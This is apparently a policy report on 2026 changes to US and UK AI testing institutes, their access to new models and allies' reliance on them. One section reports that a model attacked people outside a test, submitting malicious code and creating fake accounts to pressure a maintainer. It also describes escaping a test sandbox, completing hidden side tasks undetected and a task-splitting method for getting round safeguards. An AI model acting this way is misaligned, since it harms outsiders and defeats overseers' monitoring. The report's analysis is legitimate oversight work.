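There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has altered a finding. There is much stronger evidence that findings have been withheld, since publication was halted, reportedly for security reasons rather than to help the industry. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre in the week before the halt became public.

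The informality of the arrangement is also a problem. With a formal transfer, outsiders would at least know who supervises the testers and whom to ask about a missing report. Currently, Raman is the acting head, Lutnick's department employs the staff, and an unnamed office receives their reports, so a foreign official asking why a finding has not appeared could reasonably write to any of them. Any future director will also know that the White House removed Burns in four days, and will have a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions even if nobody asks them to.

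### Do allies still receive results in confidence?

No public evidence shows whether the centre still gives allies its unpublished results on American models. Confidential sharing is hard to observe, and a government that receives such results has good reasons not to disclose this.

The joint test of Kimi K3 is the best sign of continued contact. British and American staff worked on the same evaluation a month after the halt, so the British testers must have seen at least some of the results before the public did. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that Moonshot was about to give away. Other governments can infer little from that cooperation about whether the centre would share its findings on an unreleased Google or OpenAI model.

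The executive order doesn't name allies among those who may receive the classified assessments, but it doesn't forbid agencies to share with them either. The NSA's leading role might help a few countries, because the agency has exchanged intelligence with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades and could share warnings about a model's hacking capabilities the same way. Most states that rely on the institutes have no such channel. Even in those four countries, the warnings would go to intelligence agencies, which might not be free to pass them on to the ministry that decides whether hospitals can use the model.

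Britain is the ally most likely to receive confidential results, because the two institutes have a memorandum and have run joint tests. Yet in 2026 the White House briefly asked developers to keep new models from British testers. If access was uncertain for the closest partner, other countries should not assume that they are receiving findings privately by another route.

### What the White House Accord may show

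On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with President Trump. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", the Associated Press (AP) reported. In early November the AP reported that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not among the six.

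By January, other governments should be able to ask each company whether it has a safety team and who its auditor is. They may also be able to read the minimum standards if the White House publishes them, though it has kept the text of its testing framework secret for four months. A foreign regulator could compare published standards with its own rules and ask companies to meet the same standards locally.

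The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and it is unclear whether anyone outside a company will read the auditors' reports. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, so early audits may have little to measure a company against except its own policies.

An audit of internal controls also has a different purpose from an evaluation. An auditor might check whether a company tested its model for help with biological weapons, whether the right manager saw the result, and whether staff could raise an objection. These things are worth knowing, and the centre was never set up to find them out. But a company can follow every step of its procedure and still release a model that breaks into networks, so a foreign ministry with a clean audit would still need somebody to test the model.

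## What happened when Washington asked developers to hold models back from the UK institute?

After the US centre stopped publishing reports on American models, the UK institute was the obvious alternative for governments that wanted an independent view of those models, because it had early access and still published reports. In September 2026 it lost part of that access. Anthropic released a model that the institute had not tested, and three weeks later the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. In October a British minister said that access would continue, but gave no terms.

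### Earlier limits on foreign users

Until the summer of 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could try their most powerful models. Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model for cyber defence. In early June the programme had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

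That month the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) recounts that the restrictions in effect banned foreign users from both models. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted security specialists, while Fable 5 was still restricted. Restoring Mythos first, although Fable has the stronger safeguards, would make sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model, because Anthropic vets Mythos users and sells Fable to anyone. The government later lifted the remaining restrictions.

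In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). It also reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House called participation "voluntary". The messages to developers about trusted partners, which the government later listed among its withheld records, give CNBC's sources some support.

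The government imposed legal restrictions in June and, by its own account, used voluntary arrangements in July. But a developer that had just lost its foreign customers because of a government order had good reason to take the next request seriously.

The UK institute kept its access throughout. It had received Mythos and Fable before release, and in July it was running cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the test. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

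### The model the institute did not receive

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved users, which at first were all American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

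About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before the launch, although similar American organisations had. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that it was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not link the decision to the institute's July findings. Those findings might still have influenced it, because the institute had publicised embarrassing behaviour by an Anthropic model, and the institute's own test environment had failed to contain that model. But Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in its own tests, and OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model in the same week, even though OpenAI rates Astra's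 cyber capabilities as "critical".

The American-only launch suggests a simpler explanation, that the institute missed out because it is not an American organisation. This doesn't establish who restricted the launch, but Anthropic's remark about working with the US government suggests that officials had at least some say.

The British response was restrained. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but avoided saying whether it had received this model. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, later acknowledged that it had not. Others were more worried. Kelly describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports concern in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models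 in future.

### The request

On 22 September President Trump and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations in New York. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly among the officials who told the US centre to stop publishing.

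Politico's story relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters summary carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

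The senior American official gave two reasons: the developers are "American companies", and the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The second reason is better, because if a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, those agencies will want to repair the flaws before more people have the model. But it is a stronger argument against giving the model to hundreds of partners than against giving it to one allied testing body that tells developers about the weaknesses it finds.

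The official also said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the UK institute's record of early access, including to Astra at the start of the same month. Both can be true if American testers finished first each time, which would mean the UK institute had been waiting for them for a while without anyone outside noticing.

A delay can shut British testers out of pre-release testing even if nobody refuses them access. Suppose American officials use the full 30 days of early access that the June executive order provides for, and the company launches on day 31. The British testers then get the model on the same day as the public, and the developer can't act on their findings before launch. They would get early access only if the American review ended sooner or the company delayed its release, which would help its competitors.

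Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied with the request so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet.

### What the public record supports

Much of this account depends on anonymous sources, so the table separates what people have said on the record from what rests on those sources or on inference.

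| Claim | Date in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | 1 September | Anthropic's own announcement |
| The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | Reported by 9 September | *Financial Times* report, which de Zoete later confirmed |
| The White House asked both developers to wait for a US review | Reported 24 September | Two unnamed people in Politico, then an unnamed British official |
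| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Not known | Politico's reading of events; Anthropic gave no reason |
| The US government withdrew the request | Reported 11 October | *Telegraph* report, with no immediate comment from Trump's representatives |
| The institute will keep its early access | 12 October | A British minister, on the record |

The evidence that Washington made the request is fairly strong, since officials of both governments described it and a minister later spoke about the effort to keep access. The evidence linking the request to Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Anthropic launched that model more than three weeks before Politico's story, and nobody has said publicly when the White House made its request. If the request came in August, it probably explains why Anthropic left the institute out, but if it came in mid-September, Anthropic had already done so for some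 other reason or after an earlier conversation with officials.

The same uncertainty affects the models released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the request as covering them and counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But the models had been on sale for two days when Politico published its story. The institute may well have missed its chance to test them before release, though neither company confirmed this.

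### What others tested, and what the institute missed

Mythos 5.1 was still tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the company's own staff ran most of the evaluations. In one, the model wrote working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 52% for Claude Opus 5.

Outside testers contributed too. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, looked at whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's judgment that the risk was low. Three firms attacked the cyber safeguards of the public version, Fable 5.1:

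- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they did get one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker. It got no working attack in 24 scenarios, and useful answers to only 2 of 200 risky questions.

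This substantial work reduces the chance that a glaring weakness in Fable 5.1's safeguards went unnoticed. But Anthropic chose the testers and published the results itself. The three firms also tested whether a stranger could misuse the public version, not what the model can do for someone with the less restricted one.

The UK institute would probably have added most on loss of control. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing a hidden side task without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also reported that, during an outside partner's test, the model used a flaw in its closed test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. The institute's testers had built tasks on very similar behaviour and had just spent weeks studying how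 Mythos 5.1's predecessor escaped from one of their tests, so a second opinion from them before the launch would have been useful.

The UK institute's testers could at least use Fable 5.1 like any other customer from the day it launched. Because it is the same model as Mythos 5.1, they could learn much about both. But testers using the public version have to get past its safeguards before they can measure the model's underlying capabilities, so a failed attack may show only that the safeguards worked. They also lost the chance to test before launch, when a developer can still fix a problem quietly.

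Outsiders without access to the restricted version mostly have to rely on the developer's documents. A centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, had already studied such documents for the previous models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's safety document with four earlier ones and with others from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. It did not set out to test the models, and although this kind of careful reading can reveal that a test is missing, it cannot replace the test.

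### The reversal and its terms

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could now give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House (Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

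The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the outcome. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access, and that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The *Telegraph* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, but he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

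Nobody in Washington has publicly explained the decision. Reuters saw it as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work, and mentioned that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. American officials may also have finished examining the September models, which would have given them less reason to keep the British waiting. In that case, the change was smaller than the headlines suggested, and the question of whether to hold models back from the UK institute will come up again with the next important model.

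The terms matter more than the motives, and neither government has published any. As Reuters described it, the White House stopped objecting to early access, which is different from requiring developers to give it. The public record leaves these points open:

- whether American officials still test each model first, and how long they may take;
- whether the British testers get versions with weakened safeguards, or only the version that goes on sale;
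- whether the institute may publish its findings on these models or pass them to third countries;
- whether the US government will give notice before it makes such a request again.

It is also unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, which may or may not include Mythos 5.1, then six weeks old. On 23 October the institute published its analysis of the July incident, so the dispute did not stop it from writing critically about an Anthropic model. But that analysis covered Mythos 5, which the institute already had.

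When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### How a decision in Washington reaches a third country

A government with no testers of its own and no agreement with Washington might have its cyber agency wait for the UK institute's view of each new American model before letting power companies and hospitals connect the model to their systems. The agency would depend on the institute to test the model and share its findings, and the institute would depend on the developer to hand the model over voluntarily. The US government can influence an American developer by means ranging from an informal request to an export ban.

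A White House request to the developer can therefore stop the evidence from reaching the agency, even if nobody in Washington was thinking about that country.

An agency that relies on British tests may not realize that the UK institute did not test a particular model. Mythos 5.1 had been out for about a week before the press reported that the institute had not tested it. During that week, a foreign official could have wrongly assumed that the institute had tested the model as usual and found nothing worth announcing. The agency should ask for each model whether the institute tested it before release.

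Washington controls only the models that American companies hold privately. It could not have stopped the institute from testing Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models once their makers had released them for anyone to download. The British estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones still require testing both kinds, but access to the open ones is safe. A state that mostly uses open models is therefore much less exposed to such requests than one whose hospitals rely on Claude or ChatGPT.

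### Fragile, or worth restoring?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November that the institute can no longer assume it will have privileged access. Narayan's caution supports the same conclusion. The US government had restricted foreign access to new models twice in four months, mostly for reasons of its own security, and both times the developers either had little choice or chose not to resist openly.

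A more hopeful reading is that the quick reversal shows how much everyone involved values the institute. Developers benefit from its tests, and the US centre worked with it as recently as July. British ministers thought access to the models was important enough to lobby for, and the White House gave way within weeks.

The interruption lasted longer than the usual figure of 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the *Telegraph*'s. The institute was without Mythos 5.1 from at least its launch on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI released that model and its public counterpart, Astra, Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. Astra is the only one the institute is known to have tested before release. At this rate, a six-week gap can cover most of a generation of models.

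Both readings are right about Britain, but the pessimistic one matters more for a third country. Britain regained access because it has the best-funded institute of its kind, a close alliance with the US, a minister who could lobby the White House and a king who could invite the executives to a summit. A smaller state that relies on the institute has none of these. It benefited this time only because its interests happened to match Britain's. If Washington had offered to restore access on condition that Britain didn't share the findings, British ministers would have had a strong reason to accept, and the smaller state might never have learned of the deal.

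### Could Britain make access a legal right?

Only legislation could give the institute a right to test models before release, and no such legislation seems to have advanced during the dispute. Anneliese Dodds called for compulsory vetting, but ministers responded with diplomacy. The changes they were considering to a cyber security bill did not include access for testers.

Labour MP Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, was due to be presented to Parliament on 8 September, just as the Mythos 5.1 story broke. According to Jones, the bill would ban anyone from building superintelligent AI in Britain, and ministers would have to watch for systems that might lead to it and limit them. Backbench bills like this rarely become law without the government's support. Even if this one did, a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would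 not give the institute a right to test a model built in San Francisco.

A legal right of access would help in some cases. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to give the institute access a fixed number of days before the sale begins. If the White House informally asked a developer to hold a model back, the developer could then cite its legal duty, which is easier than refusing as a favour to the British. The requirement would have covered Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, and therefore the underlying model it shares with Mythos 5.1.

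The law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not at first offer that version to anyone in Britain. It would protect the institute's access if Washington only asked developers to withhold a model, but it could not override an American export ban like the one in June. A company facing both the law and a ban would have to break one country's law or leave the British market until the conflict was over, and the American government has far more power over an American company. Some developers might also launch later in Britain to avoid the test, and British customers would have to wait.

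## Which states rely on the two institutes, and how did they respond?

When Britain lost early access to new models in September 2026, it lobbied Washington. Most other governments had less to lose, because they are only known to use the two institutes' methods, software and advice on testing. There is little public evidence that they receive the institutes' unpublished results or base decisions on the published ones.

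### The International Network

The International Network is the main channel between the two institutes and other governments' testers. Institutes and government offices from nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy, which had joined the Seoul statement six months earlier, were not members in their own right, while Kenya was new to the group. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest ways to reduce them.

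They had already tried a joint test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published the day before the launch, describes a "proof-of-concept" test on a single general-purpose model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The institutes wanted to learn how to run a test across borders. This takes practice because two teams can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores if one allows longer answers or marks more strictly.

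The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, so a good result from an English-speaking institute may not hold elsewhere. The department dates its account 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

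In July 2025 the same three countries led a third exercise, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three Network members that ran the cybersecurity tests, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

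The members designed these exercises to improve testing, not to judge a particular model. A regulator could adopt the methods but would still have to test the model its hospitals wanted to buy.

The lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every founding member except the United States, which had helped to lead the first. Its absence from the second exercise may have little to do with the change of president, since the members must have started work on it well before February. The third came six weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the US centre its new tasks. In any case, the other members had shown by mid-2025 that they could run a joint test without the Americans, though they had not yet tried one without the British.

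### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety" from its name, as both institutes had done earlier that year. After a meeting in San Diego it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributes the new name to the group's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It discusses trust and adoption at some length but never uses the word "risk".

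The new vocabulary probably suited the US government. That autumn it had signed deals with the UK and Japan that described cooperation between their institutes mainly in terms of standards and metrology, the science of measurement. But no public document shows that the Americans asked for the new name, and the new name describes the three joint exercises more accurately than the old one did. The real loss is that the stated purpose no longer includes suggesting solutions to the risks the members find, as it did in 2024.

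The US was still listed as a member when the Network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. By then the members had completed their first guidance on good practice, written mainly for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers four stages of an evaluation:

- deciding what the test is for and choosing suitable benchmarks;
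- keeping the model's settings and the marking consistent, so that others can compare the scores;
- repeatedly improving the prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can;
- keeping logs and tracking down errors.

The guidance builds on a NIST document, so the Network still depends on American technical work, though in a form that members can keep and edit.

Some members also wrote their own papers. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The paper came out the same year American officials told the US centre to stop publishing. France's institute advised testers with little money to start by asking what decision a test would inform and which results would change that decision, and then to try a cheap version first.

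### What the written agreements promise

Several governments also have bilateral agreements with the UK or the US. None of the published texts or summaries entitles a partner to the results of a particular test.

The oldest is the memorandum that the US and UK agreed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it cautiously: the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges, and share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts. Developers provide unreleased models under such contracts, and the memorandum does not override one that forbids the UK institute from sharing a result.

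The only measurable item in the published summary is at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The two teams trusted each other and went well beyond that later in the year, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, but nothing in the summary required them to.

In November 2024 the UK made a similar agreement with Singapore. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) mentions joint research, developing testing frameworks, more information sharing, and rules on who owns the resulting intellectual property.

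The American agreements of 2025 instead cover whole areas of technology, such as quantum computing and nuclear fusion, and the testing institutes are one item in a long list. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, signed with the UK on 18 September 2025, gives the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The memorandum does not mention joint tests or the sharing of results. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), signed on 28 October, goes further and refers to "refocusing" the partnership between the Japanese and American institutes, partly on how particular industries use AI, to encourage adoption.

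| Agreement | What it offers on testing | Legally binding? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024 | At least one joint test on a public model; information, subject to laws and contracts | Not stated in the published summary | Not stated in the published summary |
| UK–Singapore, November 2024 | Joint testing frameworks; more exchange of information | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
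| US–UK, September 2025 | Measurement and standards; understanding of advanced models; staff exchanges | No | Written notice by either side; 180 days if they cannot agree a date |
| US–Japan, October 2025 | Measurement and standards; understanding of advanced models and their uses | No | As above |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Information on capabilities and risks; testing practice; joint research | Not stated in the published overview | Not stated in the published overview |

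The 180 days delay the formal end of an agreement, but they offer limited protection because neither side has a legal duty to share anything during that time. When the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers, it did not have to end or break either of its agreements with Britain.

Another weakness of the 2025 US–UK deal is that it takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, so a dispute about tariffs or food could hold up a clause about testing AI. But the deal leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum does not depend on trade talks.

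South Korea signed a deal with the US in the same week as Japan, and neither deal is legally binding, according to *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025). In February 2026 the South Korean science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed to set up a working group to carry out South Korea's deal, according to The Asia Business Daily (2026).

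### South Korea lost models, not test results

Such a deal did not protect the South Korean government's access to Mythos when the US imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models four months later, in June 2026. The government and the Korean companies that had joined Project Glasswing lost their access, as 최 (2026) reported in *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄*. Two days after Anthropic announced the restrictions, the science ministry was still asking the company what exactly they covered, according to 서 (2026) in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한*.

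The public debate immediately turned to what Koreans call AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build and run its own systems. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for the country to develop its own general-purpose model and use its position in the chip industry as leverage. In July, Bae announced that the government would develop a security model for the public sector that year (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Fear of losing access to foreign models had sped up the plan, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

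On 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the president's AI council, warned that export controls could return at any time. He argued that countries with worse access to the best models could fall behind (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The next day Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, at first only for American organisations.

Ha and the other officials were talking about the models. South Korea had used Mythos to find weaknesses in software, and a Korean security model could do some of the same work. But the government could not use it to find out whether the next American model can help someone make a biological weapon. The two aims overlap somewhat, since engineers who can train a large model also know a good deal about testing one. But Ha asked whether the existing national project to build competitive models was still viable, so the country can't rely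 on that expertise yet.

South Korea has kept working with the institutes. It took part in the second and third joint exercises, and the Network met in Seoul in the summer of the export restrictions.

### Australia builds a small institute and signs with Britain

Australia was late to start testing. It helped found the Network in 2024 but was still setting up its AI Safety Institute in May 2026, when the government signed a memorandum with the UK. It signed even though the British institute had become the AI Security Institute more than a year earlier and had narrowed its focus.

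The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced that the two institutes would share research findings and information on what frontier models can do, especially in cyberattacks, and might exchange staff. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes these plans as aims. A new institute may well gain most from the staff exchanges, because its staff would keep the skills they learned from the British testers whatever happened to the memorandum.

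In July the responsible minister, Andrew Charlton, called the new body "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, doubted that the body's budget of A$29.4 million over four years, or a little over A$7 million a year, matched the task. Canada's institute has about A$10 million a year and Singapore's about A$11 million. Weatherall puts the British institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at around A$460 million.

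With so little money, Australia's AI Safety Institute shares much of its work with others. It draws on the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. It studies how AI agents interact and has its own memoranda with frontier developers. It is unclear whether these let it test models before release, but they at least let it ask developers questions when the UK can't help. Outside its ties with the UK and US, Australia also has a memorandum with Canada on exchanging information about risks, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

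The Australian institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to cover present harms to marginalised Australians as well as frontier risks. The British institute moved away from part of this work when ministers excluded bias from its focus. If Conroy's plan works, Australia will rely on British testers for cyber and similar risks and handle some social harms itself, because local knowledge matters more there. But Australia made its agreement with Britain when British early access still looked secure, four months before the September dispute.

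### Singapore spread its ties early

Singapore is more a partner of the two institutes than a dependant. A research centre at Nanyang Technological University serves as its AI safety institute, and its testers helped lead all three of the Network's exercises.

Singapore also made agreements with more than one partner before either institute changed. Two weeks after signing with the UK in November 2024, it signed an arrangement on AI safety with the EU (*Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024). These agreements were therefore not a response to the mandate changes, but Singapore was better placed than most states when the changes came.

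The Singaporean institute's most visible work since then, written for the Network's 2026 series of papers, is about testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them. A hospital's assistant, for example, combines a model with its instructions, the records it can search and the software that checks its replies. The same model may be safe in one system and dangerous in another. This approach suits a country with no frontier developer, because testing the assistant requires access to the hospital's system but usually not to an unreleased model. A request from the White House to a developer would therefore do little to stop such testing.

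However, testing a finished assistant does not show what the model could do for a criminal who gets it without the hospital's software around it. To learn that, Singapore still needs the British or American institute, or an agreement with the developer.

### Kenya has a seat but little capacity

Kenya is the only African member of the Network and by far the poorest. It took part in the second and third joint exercises but led neither, and it is not known to have tested a frontier model on its own. It is not a party to any of the bilateral agreements described above.

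Kenya therefore gets mostly what the Network offers everyone from the UK and US bodies: practice in running tests, the new guidance, and contact with professional model testers. These are useful, especially the exercise on languages, which addressed a problem that matters more to Kenya than to Britain. A British institute has little reason to check a model's safeguards in the languages Kenyans speak.

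Kenya stayed in the Network after the 2025 changes, both before and after it was renamed. It had also signed the Paris statement that the US and UK refused to sign, and helped found the platform for AI in the public interest there. The access dispute made it less likely that Britain would have results on unreleased models to share with anyone, but Kenya had no documented claim to such results and is not known to have been receiving any.

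Most of the world's governments are in an even weaker position because they are not in the Network. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is not a member. These governments can read published reports and use free software, but they have no seat at the meetings where testers discuss unpublished work. The halt to the US centre's reports on American models in June 2026 probably hurt them more than the British access dispute did, because a government that relied on a public website stopped getting reports, while one with a partner institute might still hear something informally.

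### How much of the dependence is documented

States' dependence on the two institutes is best documented for tools and methods. Several national institutes use Inspect, and the UK often helped other countries set up their own bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Network relies on the UK to coordinate it, and its first guidance builds on NIST's work. All of this largely survived the changes of 2025 and 2026.

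Dependence on American models is also well documented, at least for South Korea. But the institutes didn't cause the loss of Mythos in June and couldn't have prevented it, so we can learn little from that loss about how much South Korea relies on their tests.

The claim that other states depend on the institutes' findings is mostly an assumption. It is reasonable to think that officials in Canberra or Tokyo read a British report on a new model's hacking skills and use it when advising their power companies. But no government is publicly known to formally accept a British or American test in place of its own, as medicines regulators sometimes do with each other's factory inspections. The institutes have never offered such a test. The British institute's founders ruled out certifying any system as safe, and the Network has built shared methods rather than shared approvals.

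This limits the harm that the changes in mandate and access could have done so far. When the UK institute did not test Mythos 5.1, no foreign approval is known to have lapsed and no foreign regulator is known to have postponed a decision. If a state had legally required British testing before its hospitals could use a model, it would have had to keep Mythos 5.1 out or waive its own rule.

Informal reliance could still have done damage that nobody recorded. A ministry may decide not to hire its own testers because the UK seems to be handling the testing, and such decisions rarely appear in public documents. Governments that have not formally accepted the institutes' evidence may also lack good alternatives. Some may be letting people use new models without any independent test, and they lose nothing when an institute's mandate changes because they never used its evidence.

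## Does a change of mandate make an institute's findings less reliable?

No foreign government is known to have suffered from a false or missing finding, but that may be luck. A sceptic can argue that no state should rely on the institutes at all:

1. An institute's mandate follows the government of the day.
2. The mandate determines what the institute tests and what it tells other countries.
3. A relying state can neither see nor influence a change of mandate.
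4. Any assurance that the state bases on the institute's findings is therefore unsafe.

Concerns about the US institute's independence predate the mandate changes of 2025. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, McBride (2024) called the institute "increasingly politicized" while President Biden was still in office. McBride warned that if NIST evaluated AI systems, people would have clear incentives to influence the results, which would damage its scientific standing at home and abroad.

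### Who controls the mandate

The first premise is true of both institutes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assessed six AI governance arrangements against standards from political theory and rated the UK institute's resilience as "strained", partly because the institute has no basis in legislation and politicians had changed its scope. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgment, but nobody disputes those two facts about the institute.

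Political control of the US centre has become more direct. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a story in The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If this and the earlier reports about Cairncross are right, he helped to run the centre while restricting what other countries could learn from both institutes.

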